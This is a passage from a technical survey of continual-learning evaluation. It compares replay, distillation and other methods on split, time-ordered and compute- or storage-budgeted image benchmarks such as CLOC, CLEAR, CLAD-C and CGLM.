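Here p̄ is the average position of that class's examples in the batch. Because α is close to 1, even an unusual batch moves the prototype only slightly. The batch includes replayed images, which keep the prototypes of old classes up to date as the network changes. The replay buffer gives each class equal space, and the loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

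The first tests used tasks of equal size and a single pass over the data. The table gives final accuracy in percent, and "GEM" stands for Gradient Episodic Memory.

| Method | Uses task boundaries? | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | No | 19.8 | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| GEM | Yes | 93.3 | 24.1 | 11.1 |
| iCaRL | Yes | 84.0 | 37.3 | 10.8 |
| Reservoir replay | No | 92.2 | 42.5 | 19.6 |
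| CoPE | No | 93.9 | 48.9 | 21.6 |
| Training on shuffled data | No | 96.6 | 62.3 | 20.1 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, reservoir replay beat both methods that were given the task boundaries, and CoPE did better still. On CIFAR-100, CoPE also did slightly better than training for one pass over shuffled data, probably because replay shows the network some images more than once. RanDumb later beat CoPE on all three datasets without storing any images. The tasks in these streams still arrived in separate blocks, so the experiment hid the boundaries without removing them.

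Reservoir sampling also keeps few examples from short tasks, a weakness that doesn't show when all tasks are the same size. In a second set of tests, De Lange and Tuytelaars made one task much longer than the others. On MNIST, the long task had 2,000 images and the other four had 200 each. A reservoir buffer with 300 places holds about 214 images from the long task and 21 from each of the others, compared with about 60 from each if the tasks were equal in size.

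They also tried the class-balanced buffer with an ordinary classifier instead of prototypes. On the unequal streams, this beat reservoir replay by 10.8 percentage points on MNIST and 3.4 on CIFAR-10, and did about the same on CIFAR-100. On the equal streams, it did slightly worse than reservoir replay on all three datasets. A benchmark with equal tasks would therefore rank reservoir replay higher, even though it does worse when some periods supply much more data than others. Adding the prototypes and their loss raised accuracy on the unequal streams by another 4.0, 2.9 and 6.7 points.

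### A single pass and equal memory

The other two tests in LibContinual are about the resources a learner has within each task. One allows only a single pass over the data, in batches of ten images. Networks without pretraining do very poorly under this limit. iCaRL's accuracy, averaged over the whole sequence, was about 64% in the library's standard runs on CIFAR-100, which allow repeated passes, and about 20% in the single-pass test.

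The ranking also changed. On CIFAR-100, the replay methods BiC and LUCIR finished at 6.0% and 6.5%, below learning without forgetting, which stores no images and finished at 9.2%. Storing images evidently doesn't suffice if the network can't train on the new data long enough to learn from it. ER-ACE, a replay method for online learning, did best among the methods without pretraining, with 24.7%. Pretrained networks lost much less, and the prompt method L2P fell only from about 83% to 79%.

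LibContinual's memory test measures in megabytes everything a method stores beyond the basic network, including images, features, copies of old models, extra modules and prompts. Hsu and colleagues had also matched memory between methods, but LibContinual does so for more kinds of storage and at several budgets.

For methods without pretraining, accuracy depended heavily on memory. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to more than 90% with 100 MB. A CIFAR-10 image takes about 3 kB without compression, so 100 MB could hold about 32,500 of the 50,000 training images. Replay with that many images is close to retraining on the full dataset, which makes the result less impressive. WA reached only 82% with nearly the same memory, so how a method uses its stored images still matters.

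More memory made much less difference to pretrained networks. RanPAC rose from 88.3% to 89.6% on TinyImageNet when its memory went from 16 MB to 439 MB. L2P used more than 440 MB on every benchmark, yet another prompt method, CODA-Prompt, consistently beat it with less than 4% of that memory.

### What benchmarks leave unstated

Since the split can change the results, readers need to know how a benchmark's data was divided into tasks. Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks, chosen to cover a range of types, and recorded which properties each one specifies. All 14 specify whether the learner has task labels and boundaries, though some do so only implicitly. Other properties are much less clear.

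Only one benchmark, LIBERO, which is for robotics, specifies what varies within a task and what stays the same. Most of the others give at most a number of classes, which is a poor measure of how varied the data are. A "task" can mean telling two handwritten digits apart or training a language model on an entire instruction dataset. Benchmark papers usually describe how the tasks are constructed but rarely measure how similar they are.

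Researchers have used Split CIFAR-100 with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task, and they often assign the classes at random for each run. Two papers can therefore report results on Split CIFAR-100 after training on different sequences of tasks. Averaging over random assignments reduces the effect of an unusually easy or hard sequence, but it doesn't show how a method would perform if similar classes arrived together.

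Korte and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jhajj and Lin on a knowledge graph, a database of facts that link pairs of things. Forgetting was about 9.8 percentage points higher when Jhajj and Lin grouped the facts into tasks by relation type than when they divided them at random.

The review also found that no benchmark separates the effect of sudden change from the effect of repeated passes. Most benchmarks with sudden changes let the learner make many passes over each task. Some streams with gradual change also arrive in blocks, and some online streams contain sudden shifts, but these streams use different data. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to vary either the suddenness of the change or the number of passes on the same stream while keeping the other fixed.

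## Experiments on data kept in the order it was produced

Most experiments so far used an order that researchers chose. Some benchmarks instead sort real examples by their timestamps, so the data change as the world did, and things can disappear and come back. The model gets no task label at test time, which brings these benchmarks close to data-incremental learning. Researchers still have to choose how to score the model, and that choice can reverse a ranking, as the choice of task split can.

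### Three benchmarks with real timestamps

| Benchmark | Size | Period | What the model predicts | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOC | about 39 million photographs | up to 2014 | which of 712 regions a photograph comes from | the next photographs in the stream |
| CLEAR | 7.8 million photographs, 33,000 of them with class labels | 2004–2014 | which of 11 classes a photograph belongs to | the same period or the next one |
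| CLAD-C | 22,249 objects from 3,841 driving images | three days and nights | which of six kinds of road user an object is | images from other days and nights |

Cai, Sener and Koltun introduced CLOC (Continual Localization), a dataset of Flickr photographs, in 2021. The model is tested on each small batch before training on it, and a later test on held-out photographs measures what it has retained. *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning* (2022) dates the photographs from 2004 to 2014, while *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) gives 2007 to 2014. Even ordinary training on shuffled data reaches only 10% to 20% accuracy on held-out photographs, according to *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024). That paper also reports that about 5% of the images failed to download or decode, so different papers may use slightly different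 streams.

CLEAR sorts photographs from the same Flickr collection by upload date and divides them into 11 buckets of about 700,000. The earliest bucket is for pretraining, and each of the others has 3,300 labelled photographs. Every labelled bucket has the same 11 classes. Ten are things whose appearance changes over time, such as computers, cameras and cosplay, and the eleventh is background. CLIP picked out likely examples, and crowd workers removed the roughly 20% that it had misclassified. Because the classes stay the same from bucket to bucket, the setup is domain-incremental. The learner knows when a new bucket begins.

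*CLAD* (Verwimp, Yang and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of dashboard camera images recorded every ten seconds in four Chinese cities. One part, CLAD-C, keeps the images in chronological order. The car moves between highways and city streets often and almost suddenly, while night falls gradually and the weather changes unpredictably. The other part, CLAD-D, tests object detection on data that are not in time order. It has four tasks: clear days in the city, clear days on the highway, night, and rainy days.

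### Accuracy on the next data and on old data

Researchers can test a model on the data that arrive next or on data from the past. In the notation of the accuracy table, for a stream of T periods:

- Next-data accuracy = (1/(T − 1)) × the sum of R(i, i + 1) over i = 1, …, T − 1
- Old-data accuracy = (1/(T − 1)) × the sum of R(T, j) over j = 1, …, T − 1

Suppose a shop updates two models every month for four months. Model A trains only on the newest month's data, while model B also replays old examples. The figures are invented.

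| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2, just before training on it | 80% | 74% |
| Month 3, just before training on it | 84% | 76% |
| Month 4, just before training on it | 82% | 75% |
| Next-data accuracy | 82% | 75% |
| Month 1, at the end | 40% | 70% |
| Month 2, at the end | 50% | 72% |
| Month 3, at the end | 66% | 74% |
| Old-data accuracy | 52% | 72% |

Model A scores 7 points higher than Model B on the data that comes next, but 20 points lower on the old data. A is the better choice for a shop that only needs to recognise its current products. B may be better if customers also send back products from earlier months.

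### When losing old knowledge is harmless or useful

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining continual learning with streaming machine learning, the field that studies concept drift, and testing models on both old and new data. The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of drift.

In a virtual drift, the model receives new kinds of input, such as a driving system's first images of snow, but the right answers for the old inputs stay the same. In a real drift, the right answer changes for familiar inputs. For example, if a shop moves smartwatches from "watches" to "electronics", the same photograph needs a different label. Formally, a real drift changes P(y | x) for familiar inputs x, while a virtual drift changes only how often different inputs appear. Other papers define virtual drift somewhat differently.

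Forgetting an old answer is useful after a real drift, because that answer is now wrong. After a virtual drift, the old answer is still right, but forgetting it does harm only if the old inputs return, since the model must then learn them again and will make more mistakes in the meantime. Giannini and colleagues point out that continual learning experiments often keep testing models on classes that will never come back, even though forgetting those classes could help the model adapt. Many real drifts also change only some of the answers. For example, the shop's new rule for smartwatches doesn't change the right answers for shoes.

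Cossu and colleagues tested both kinds of drift on handwritten digits. In the virtual version, the model always had to say whether a digit was odd or even, but each part of the stream contained a new pair of digits. In the real version, all ten digits were present throughout, but each part asked one of five different questions, such as "odd or even?" or "greater than four?" The models went through the data once, and replay could store 500 images.

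The table gives each method's average score on the current and earlier parts of the stream, measured after each part. The score is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. An adaptive random forest is a standard streaming method that combines many decision trees and detects drift by itself.

| Method | New digits: average score | New digits: backward transfer | New questions: average score | New questions: backward transfer |
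|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |

With new digits, the two kinds of score ranked fine-tuning and replay in opposite order, as in the shop example. Fine-tuning did slightly better than replay on the next data, but replay did about twice as well in the table. With new questions, replay struggled to learn the current one because its stored images were labeled with answers to earlier questions. It retained slightly more than the other methods, but that knowledge was out of date.

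The low scores for new questions don't mean that the models failed. No single answer to an image of a 7 can be right for all five questions, and each score averages 15 results, only 5 of which are for the question that was current at the time. A model that mastered every current question and did no better than chance on the others would score about 5/15, or 0.33.

A task label would remove the contradiction by identifying which question the model has to answer. The model could then keep a separate head for each question, and all the old knowledge would remain correct. On the same stream, a model should therefore retain old knowledge in the task-incremental setup but forget it in the data-incremental one, unless the old questions return.

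The changes in the experiment are abrupt, and the neural networks were given the timing of each one. Changes in real streams are less distinct. Cossu and colleagues suggest that CLEAR can contain real drift because the appearance of its classes changes. By their own definition, though, most of this drift is virtual, since a laptop from 2004 is still a computer even if a newer one looks different.

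### Why testing on the same period inflates accuracy

Continual learning experiments usually split each task's data at random into a training set and a test set. With time-stamped data, the test images then come from the same period as the training images and show the same camera models and fashions. A deployed model has to work on later images, after some of these have changed.

*The CLEAR Benchmark* measures the difference by testing the same networks on held-out images from the bucket they have just learned and on images from the next bucket. Each network trained on 70% of the labelled images in a bucket. The last column below comes from separate runs under a "streaming" protocol, which uses every image in the next bucket first for testing and then for training. All figures are percentages and come from a network without pretraining.

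| Method | Same bucket | Next bucket | Next bucket, streaming protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without forgetting | 77.8 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| Replay | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| A-GEM | 76.2 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Training only on a reservoir buffer | 69.5 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| GDumb | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |

Testing on the same bucket raised accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points across all nine methods. This increase is modest but larger than most of the gaps between the top four methods. It also grows with time. A model trained on the first bucket, using pretrained features, scored about 90% on that bucket and 82% on the tenth. The streaming protocol gives higher scores partly because the networks train on all 3,300 labelled images per bucket instead of 2,310, so its scores don't isolate the inflation from same-bucket testing.

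The inflation changed the scores more than the ranking. Learning without forgetting and replay led on every test, and GDumb was always last. The CLEAR team thinks this is because GDumb trains a new network for each bucket. That is probably only part of the reason, because continuing to train one network on a reservoir buffer of the same size gained about 4 points over GDumb, while learning without forgetting gained more than 11.

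Pretraining mattered far more than the choice of method. The CLEAR team trained a larger network on the earliest bucket without labels, then froze it and trained only a linear classifier on its features. Under the streaming protocol, seven of the nine methods then scored between 90.4% and 91.4%. One of these seven kept only the newest bucket of images in its buffer, which amounts to plain fine-tuning on that bucket. It scored 91.1%, and replay scored 91.4%.

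Fine-tuning did far worse than replay on class-incremental CIFAR-100, but it can do well on CLEAR because every bucket contains all 11 classes and their appearance changes slowly. A model trained only on a small buffer filled evenly from the whole past reached 89.4% accuracy, less than one trained on the newest bucket, because by the end most of the buffer's images were old.

### When neighbouring examples share a label

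Testing a model on the very next image can inflate its measured accuracy. People often upload several photographs of the same place together, so the correct label for one photograph is a good guess for the next.

Al Kader Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues showed how much this matters in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (2023). They tested a "blind" classifier, which does not use the images and predicts the most common label among the last K examples, on CLOC and on Continual Google Landmarks (CGLM). CGLM, introduced in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* (2023), is a stream of about 430,000 dated photographs of 10,788 landmarks. The blind classifier scored 50% on CGLM by repeating the previous label and 17% on CLOC by using the last ten labels. Their random baseline scored 0.01% on CGLM and 2% on CLOC.

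A neural network can exploit the same pattern. Al Kader Hammoud and colleagues built a method, OverAdapt, to do this deliberately. It trains only the last layer of a pretrained network, and only on the newest images. They compared it with training the whole network on either the newest images or a random sample of all the images so far.

| Images used for training | Part trained | CGLM, next images | CGLM, old images | CLOC, next images | CLOC, old images |
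|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest (OverAdapt) | Last layer | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Newest | Whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| Random sample of all past images | Whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

In accuracy on the next images, OverAdapt beat the best existing method on CGLM by more than 30 points and came second on CLOC to ACM, which stores features from a pretrained network and labels a photograph by its nearest neighbours. But OverAdapt had forgotten almost everything. It also started from a different pretrained network, so the fairest comparison is between the lower two rows, which show the same reversal.

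#### Testing slightly further ahead

The proposed remedy is to skip some images before testing. After training on image t, the model predicts the label of image t + 1 + S instead of image t + 1. Al Kader Hammoud and colleagues call the result near-future accuracy. They choose S as follows:

1. Run the blind classifier with larger and larger gaps.
2. Stop at the smallest gap for which it does about as badly as random guessing.
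3. Use that gap to test every method.

They choose the smallest such gap because the data could change over a longer one, and the test would no longer measure adaptation to current conditions. This gives S = 256 for CGLM and S = 16,384 for CLOC. The CLOC gap covers only a day or two on average, because the dataset has 39 million photographs taken over eight to ten years, or more than 10,000 a day.

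With the gap in place, the methods that trained on the newest images lost about 70 points of accuracy on CGLM. Training on random past images was about as accurate as before, which put it well ahead. In a larger comparison with several updates per batch, the best method on both streams was CosineFC, which trains on random past images and compares the direction of an image's features with that of each class. It reached 38% accuracy on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. It also retained old knowledge well, with 77% accuracy on old CGLM images.

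Al Kader Hammoud and colleagues conclude that remembering and adapting go together, because a model that remembers the Eiffel Tower can recognise it in unfamiliar weather. This makes sense for landmarks and places, where the right answers rarely change. The conclusion may not hold after a real drift, as the experiment with changing questions showed.

The objection applies more strongly to later uses of CLOC than to the original results. Cai, Sener and Koltun tested on photographs from a different user, which removed some of the short-term repetition. Later papers generally dropped this filter and tested directly on the next photographs. In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (2023), Ghunaim and colleagues found that replay did best on CLOC under time limits, but they acknowledge that replay may have benefited from this repetition.

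Repeated labels are not always a flaw in the test, because a system that learns the correct label for one photograph before it has to label the next could reasonably use that label to predict the next one. Few systems get labels that quickly, so for a deployed model, a sensible gap between the last training photograph and the test photograph would be at least the time labels take to arrive.

### Streams in which old classes return

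Verwimp and colleagues cite Cossu and others, who argued that benchmarks in which old classes never return make continual learning artificially difficult. In CLAD-C, classes disappear and return as the car's surroundings change. Pedestrians become much rarer when the car is on a highway at night, then more common again in the city by day. Every class except cars temporarily disappears from the stream at some point.

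Cars are also far more common than anything else, so ordinary accuracy would mostly measure how well the model recognises cars. CLAD-C instead uses an average over classes. With C classes, a set of test times 𝒯, and A(t, c) as the accuracy on class c at time t,

average mean class accuracy = (1/(|𝒯| × C)) × the sum of A(t, c) over all test times and classes

A model that always answers "car" would score only 1/6, or about 17%. Models are tested at switches between day and night on images from all the conditions in the stream, so the score includes both conditions the model has already seen and ones it hasn't.

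Fine-tuning a pretrained network scored 36.8%. Its accuracy on each class rose and fell with how often that class was appearing. Replay scored 53.5% with 1,000 stored objects, divided equally among the classes. Replay therefore still helped when classes returned, even with only three days of data.

The 17-point gain doesn't come only from preventing forgetting. The replay method also added stored objects to each batch until every class had a minimum number of examples, which would help with rare classes such as tricycles even if the network forgot nothing. Comparing the method with fine-tuning on class-balanced new data would help separate the two effects.

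CLAD-C and CLEAR show that repetition alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. In CLEAR, every bucket contains all the classes in equal numbers, and fine-tuning does nearly as well as replay. In CLAD-C, some classes are rare and absent for long stretches, and fine-tuning does much worse. The networks and data differ too, but the length of the absences probably matters, since a network forgets more about a class the longer it trains without it.

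### Recent benchmarks and the cost of changing the order

Newer benchmarks don't always keep real data in order. The network traffic that Filat and colleagues used in 2026 was chronological, and Cossu and colleagues mention a recent satellite-image benchmark designed for streaming continual learning. But *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) regroups real driving logs by type of scene. Its benchmark updates a driving planner, which chooses the car's path, on seven groups of scenes in turn, including one with traffic lights and another with a stationary car.

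Replay looked essential with the groups in one order and almost useless with the order reversed, so a benchmark that tests only one order can be misleading. One planner scored 0.82 in simulated driving before any updates. After updates in the main order, it scored 0.83 with replay and 0.32 without. In the reverse order, it scored 0.79 with replay and 0.78 without. In the main order without replay, the average score after the first six updates was still about 0.79, so almost all of the loss came from the last update. Neither order is the one in which the scenes occurred, so the experiment can't show how much replay would have helped in practice.

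The benchmark also compares each updated planner with the one already in service, which neither next-data nor old-data accuracy does. For seven groups,

change from the deployed planner = average change just after learning each group + (6/7) × backward transfer

In 12 runs with the other planner, backward transfer showed no detectable loss, but the final planner drove worse than the deployed one every time. On average, the updates had already made the planner worse than the deployed one on each group by the time it finished learning that group. A company deciding whether to release an update would need to compare the updated model with the deployed one, because a model can retain everything it learned from the updates and still perform worse.

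## Experiments that limit computing time as well as storage

An operator who updates a model has to pay for the training and finish it before the data change. Most benchmarks limit what the learner can store but let it train on each task for as long as it needs. In a task-based benchmark, the storage limit makes the problem hard, because a learner that could keep every task's data could retrain on all of it. Cho, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Forgetting*, give the usual allowance as 20 images per class, which is 4% of the training data on CIFAR-100. Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning*, found that more than half of the papers they reviewed don't mention the cost of computing.

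These priorities reverse when data arrives quickly. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, give the example of Twitter, where users posted about 350,000 messages a minute and a model might have to check each one for hate speech or misinformation. A method that takes ten minutes to train on one minute of messages would fall about 3 million messages behind, and an out-of-date model would have to check those messages as they arrived.

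### The price of storage and of training

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023), compared the costs of storage and computing at Google Cloud prices. Storage cost 2 cents per gigabyte per month. They put ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, at 33 GB, which would cost 66 cents a month to store. Training a continual learner on it once, with a million updates on a $3-an-hour GPU, cost about $500, enough to store the dataset for about 63 years.

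The 33 GB is about 28 kB per photograph, so the files must be compressed. Uncompressed, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, the photographs would take up about 181 GB and cost $3.61 a month to store, which is still less than 1% of the price of one training run.

The ratio is about the same at somewhat newer prices. In 2025 Cho and colleagues quoted Amazon's charges as just over $30 an hour for a machine with eight A100 GPUs and just under $25 a month for a terabyte of storage. Both are about 25% higher than the Google figures, which brings the training run to roughly $625 and the storage to 83 cents a month. Larger models would widen the gap. Cheaper or faster GPUs would narrow it, but even if training became ten times cheaper, one run would still cost as much as six years of storage.

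These figures cover only keeping the data in a data centre, so they don't apply to phones or to operators who aren't allowed to keep the data.

### Giving every method the same computing budget

Prabhu and colleagues then ran an experiment in which the learner could store every image it had seen but could make only a fixed number of updates at each step of the stream. They used three streams, each with 20 steps.

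| | ImageNet2K, shuffled | ImageNet2K, by class | CGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of new images | random | about 50 new classes per step | by date |
| Images stored at the start | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | none |
| New images per step | 60,000 | 60,000 | 29,000 |
| Updates per step | 400 | 400 | 100 |

ImageNet2K adds 1,000 new classes to the original 1,000. Prabhu and colleagues call its shuffled version data-incremental, and it withholds task labels and boundaries. But the mixture of new images stays the same throughout, so the only real change is from the old classes to the new ones. CGLM, the stream of dated landmark photographs, is closer to what a deployed model would receive.

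On ImageNet2K, the learner made 400 updates per step with 1,500 images each, so it could process 600,000 images per step. That was 40% of the 1.5 million images in storage by step 5, and 25% of the 2.4 million in storage by step 20. A computing budget therefore limits both replay and learning from new data, even when storage is unlimited. If the learner samples evenly from everything in storage, about three-quarters of the images that arrive at step 20 go unused during that step.

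The baseline was a simple form of replay that drew equally from all the classes in storage and trained a pretrained network in the ordinary way. Prabhu and colleagues compared it with other ways of choosing examples, four kinds of distillation, and five corrections to the output layer. They left out most methods that give each task its own parameters, because these need task labels.

#### How they equalised the cost

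An update has a forward pass, which computes the network's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a plain update takes about three times as much as a forward pass alone.

Some methods choose examples by first running candidates through the network, for instance to find those with the highest loss. Prabhu and colleagues allowed three candidates for every example used, which adds three units and doubles the computation, so these methods got half as many updates. Distillation methods got two-thirds as many because they also need a forward pass through the old model.

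That allowance for distillation looks slightly too strict. With one extra unit, an update takes 4/3 as much computation as a plain one, the figure Ghunaim and colleagues also use. Distillation should therefore have had 300 updates per step on ImageNet2K, but it had 267.

#### What happened

Simple replay beat one of the best distillation methods by 55.9% to 54.9% on shuffled ImageNet2K, by 64.9% to 64.0% on the version ordered by class, and by 35.7% to 26.4% on CGLM. The missing updates might account for the two small gaps, but probably not for the large one on CGLM.

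The methods of choosing examples that required a lot of computation did worse than choosing at random. Those that required little computation all performed about the same, except for training only on the newest data, which made the network forget the original ImageNet classes.

The corrections to the output layer need almost no extra computation, so those methods got the full number of updates. Some helped early in the stream, but none consistently beat simple replay, and the computing limit can't explain that. Many of these corrections counteract a bias towards recent classes, and drawing equally from a complete store of old data probably removes most of that bias already.

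On shuffled ImageNet2K, every continual method, including simple replay, did worse than a reference model retrained at step t on all the data so far, using t steps' worth of computing. Retraining this way at every step would take 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 step budgets instead of 20, or 10.5 times as much computing.

#### Two hundred steps

Prabhu and colleagues also split the streams into 50 and 200 steps while keeping the total budget the same. With 200 steps on CGLM, each step brought only about 2,900 new images, and simple replay had 10 updates per step while distillation had 7. Simple replay still did best, and the distillation methods ranked in roughly the same order as before.

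In the earlier GDumb experiments, rankings could change a lot with the number of steps. Prabhu and colleagues attribute the difference to computing, because those experiments didn't hold the total amount of training fixed as the number of steps grew. Some of the apparent effect of a task split may therefore come from how much training the split allows.

The number of updates allowed per step mattered more than the number of steps. On CGLM, distillation finished 11.4 points behind simple replay with 40 updates per step and 3.9 points behind with 400. At 400 updates, the model can make roughly one pass over everything in storage.

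This pattern helps explain why methods that need more computing per update do worse. If an update takes k times as much computing as a plain one, a budget of C plain updates allows only C/k of them, and each must improve the network enough to make up for the plain updates it replaces. Distillation uses its extra computing on an old model's outputs, which are an indirect record of data that the learner still has in storage. When the network has seen only part of those data, training on another batch of real examples helps more. As the budget grows, extra batches add less, and the disadvantage of the slower methods shrinks.

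Updating only the last layer of the network also saves computation, which allows three times as many updates. On CGLM, this method finished 23.7 points behind training the whole network when both started from ImageNet features, but only 9.5 points behind with stronger pretraining on Instagram images.

### A stream that does not wait

In that experiment, every method could finish its updates before the next test. Ghunaim and colleagues instead kept new data arriving while the methods trained. On CLOC, a stream of geotagged photographs, a model predicts where 128 new photographs were taken, then trains on them together with 128 from its buffer. They set the speed of the stream so that simple replay could just keep up. A slower method is still training when the next batch arrives, so it predicts with the last finished version of its model and never trains on the batches it misses.

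PoLRS, for example, trains three copies of the model in order to adjust the learning rate, so each update takes three times as much computing. Suppose 12 batches arrive, or 1,536 photographs:

1. Simple replay trains on all 12 batches.
2. PoLRS starts training on batch 1. Batches 2 and 3 arrive before it has finished, so the old model labels them and PoLRS skips them in training.
3. PoLRS then trains on batch 4, skips 5 and 6, and so on. It trains on batches 1, 4, 7 and 10.

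PoLRS learns from 512 of the new photographs and misses the other 1,024. Its predictions also come from an older model.

The table gives average accuracy on the next photographs in percent. The share of batches follows from the cost.

| Method | What it adds to simple replay | Cost of an update | New batches used | Accuracy, 10,000 stored | Accuracy, 40,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | nothing | 1 | 100% | 18.1 | 20.3 |
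| ACE | a different loss | 1 | 100% | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | distillation | 1.33 | 75% | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| RWalk | a weight penalty | 2 | 50% | 14.6 | 16.1 |
| MIR | a search for stored images at risk of being forgotten | 2.5 | 40% | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| PoLRS | three copies of the model | 3 | 33% | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| GSS | a search for varied images to store | 6 | 17% | 8.0 | 9.1 |

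Methods that needed more computation were less accurate, almost without exception. Simple replay with 10,000 stored images also beat four of the other methods with 40,000, so on this stream being faster helped more than storing four times as many images.

Ghunaim and colleagues tested whether the slow methods lost only because they saw fewer photographs. They slowed simple replay to match each method, so that it trained on the same reduced number of batches and used the spare time for extra updates. Simple replay still beat every method it was matched to, though its lead over GSS was at most 3.5 points.

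An operator could also buy enough hardware for a method that needs more computing to keep up with the stream. Ghunaim and colleagues simulated this by slowing the stream so that no method had to skip any data. RWalk then beat simple replay, which would have looked like a success in most papers. But when simple replay used the same extra computing for more updates, it beat RWalk easily. It also beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

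The fast-stream results probably exaggerate the harm from delay, because neighbouring photographs in CLOC often share a label. The experiment also reveals every label immediately, and most methods ran with the settings from their original papers, often chosen for much smaller datasets. The slow-stream comparison avoids the delay but not the other problems.

### When storage is the real limit

Cloud prices matter little for a device that has to learn on its own. Verwimp and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling and training. Learning on the device would keep the pictures private, but such devices have little memory and computing power. On the smallest ones, reading and writing memory can take up to about 99% of the energy, so replaying stored images adds to energy use even when there is room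 to store them.

A storage limit hurts replay more when the examples are large. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) puts 20,000 uncompressed ImageNet photographs at about 3,010 MB, against 45 MB for the network, a ResNet-18. Methods without replay also need extra storage. Distillation keeps a second copy of the network, and elastic weight consolidation stores about three times as many numbers as the network alone, as *CLoG* (2024) points out. One extra copy of ResNet-18 takes as much space as about 14,500 CIFAR images or about 300 uncompressed ImageNet photographs. The same limit in megabytes can therefore favour replay on small images and distillation on large ones.

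Cho and colleagues measured how rankings change with storage on class-incremental CIFAR-100. The table gives average accuracy in percent by the share of old data kept.

| Method | 4% | 16% | 40% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 48.6 | 63.8 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| BiC (corrects the output layer) | 53.7 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 72.5 |
| WA (corrects the output layer) | 61.3 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| FOSTER (enlarges the network) | 66.2 | 67.7 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
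| Cho and colleagues' method | 52.2 | 66.9 | 74.5 | 77.7 |

With 4% of the data, simple replay is almost 18 points behind FOSTER. With 80%, it is less than 2 points behind and ahead of both output-layer corrections. FOSTER takes four to five times as long to train, so its small lead at 80% would hardly justify the extra training time where computing is expensive. However, Verwimp and colleagues cite some evidence in favor of enlarging the network, a 2023 study by Chavan and others in which DER looked promising under limited computing. DER adds parameters for each task and is unrelated to Dark Experience Replay.

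More storage also made the network worse at learning new classes, because old data came to dominate the training batches. To counter this, Cho and colleagues' method moves the weights that seem least useful for the new task halfway back to their earlier values, then averages the weights over the rest of training. The method takes about as much computation as simple replay.

Privacy is the other common argument for a small buffer. Prabhu and colleagues answer that even a small buffer breaks a rule against keeping data, and that researchers have reconstructed training images from a trained network alone. These are good objections to a benchmark that allows 20 images per class in the name of privacy. They don't help an operator whose contract requires it to delete the raw data but lets it keep the model, because it can't replay real examples. The ranking of methods may then be quite different.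 In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, for example, the generative classifier beat replay on class-incremental CIFAR-100 without storing any images.

### Limiting both at once

*Budgeted Online Continual Learning by Adaptive Layer Freezing and Frequency-based Sampling* (Seo, Koh and Choi, 2024) gave every method the same number of arithmetic operations for training and the same number of bytes for storage. The bytes cover saved outputs and copies of the model as well as images, much as in the memory test by Li and colleagues. The three data streams were ImageNet, with a mixture of classes that changed gradually, and two versions of CLEAR (CLEAR-10 and the larger CLEAR-100).

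The table shows 6 of the 12 methods. The first column gives average accuracy over the whole stream, and the others give final accuracy, all in percent.

| Method | ImageNet, average | ImageNet, final | CLEAR-10, final | CLEAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 20.0 | 32.6 | 72.3 | 44.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay, second version | 23.5 | 29.8 | 71.5 | 39.9 |
| X-DER | 27.5 | 34.5 | 69.7 | 33.7 |
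| LiDER | 27.7 | 34.7 | 69.2 | 39.9 |
| MIR | 7.5 | 17.0 | 70.5 | 34.9 |
| aL-SAR (Seo and colleagues) | 33.2 | 35.0 | 74.4 | 47.6 |

Among the established methods, simple replay does best on both versions of CLEAR, but X-DER and LiDER, which also use replay, do better on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures come from a single run, so the differences of a few tenths of a point in final accuracy mean little, but the 7-point lead over simple replay in average accuracy is less likely to be due to chance.

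Seo and colleagues' method, which is also a form of replay, performs best in all their comparisons. It favours stored examples that the network hasn't trained on much recently, and accounts for how much training on one class helps or harms another. It gets this information from ordinary training, so it needs no extra passes through the network. It also skips the backward pass through early layers when those layers would learn little from a batch. Neither step uses task labels or boundaries.

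On CIFAR-100, choosing examples carefully raised final accuracy from 37.8% to 42.7% for about 5% more computing. Skipping layers then reduced total computing to 10% below that of the plain version, with almost no loss of accuracy. Careful selection can therefore improve accuracy under a fixed computing budget if the selection takes little computing, which it didn't for the methods that Prabhu and colleagues tested.

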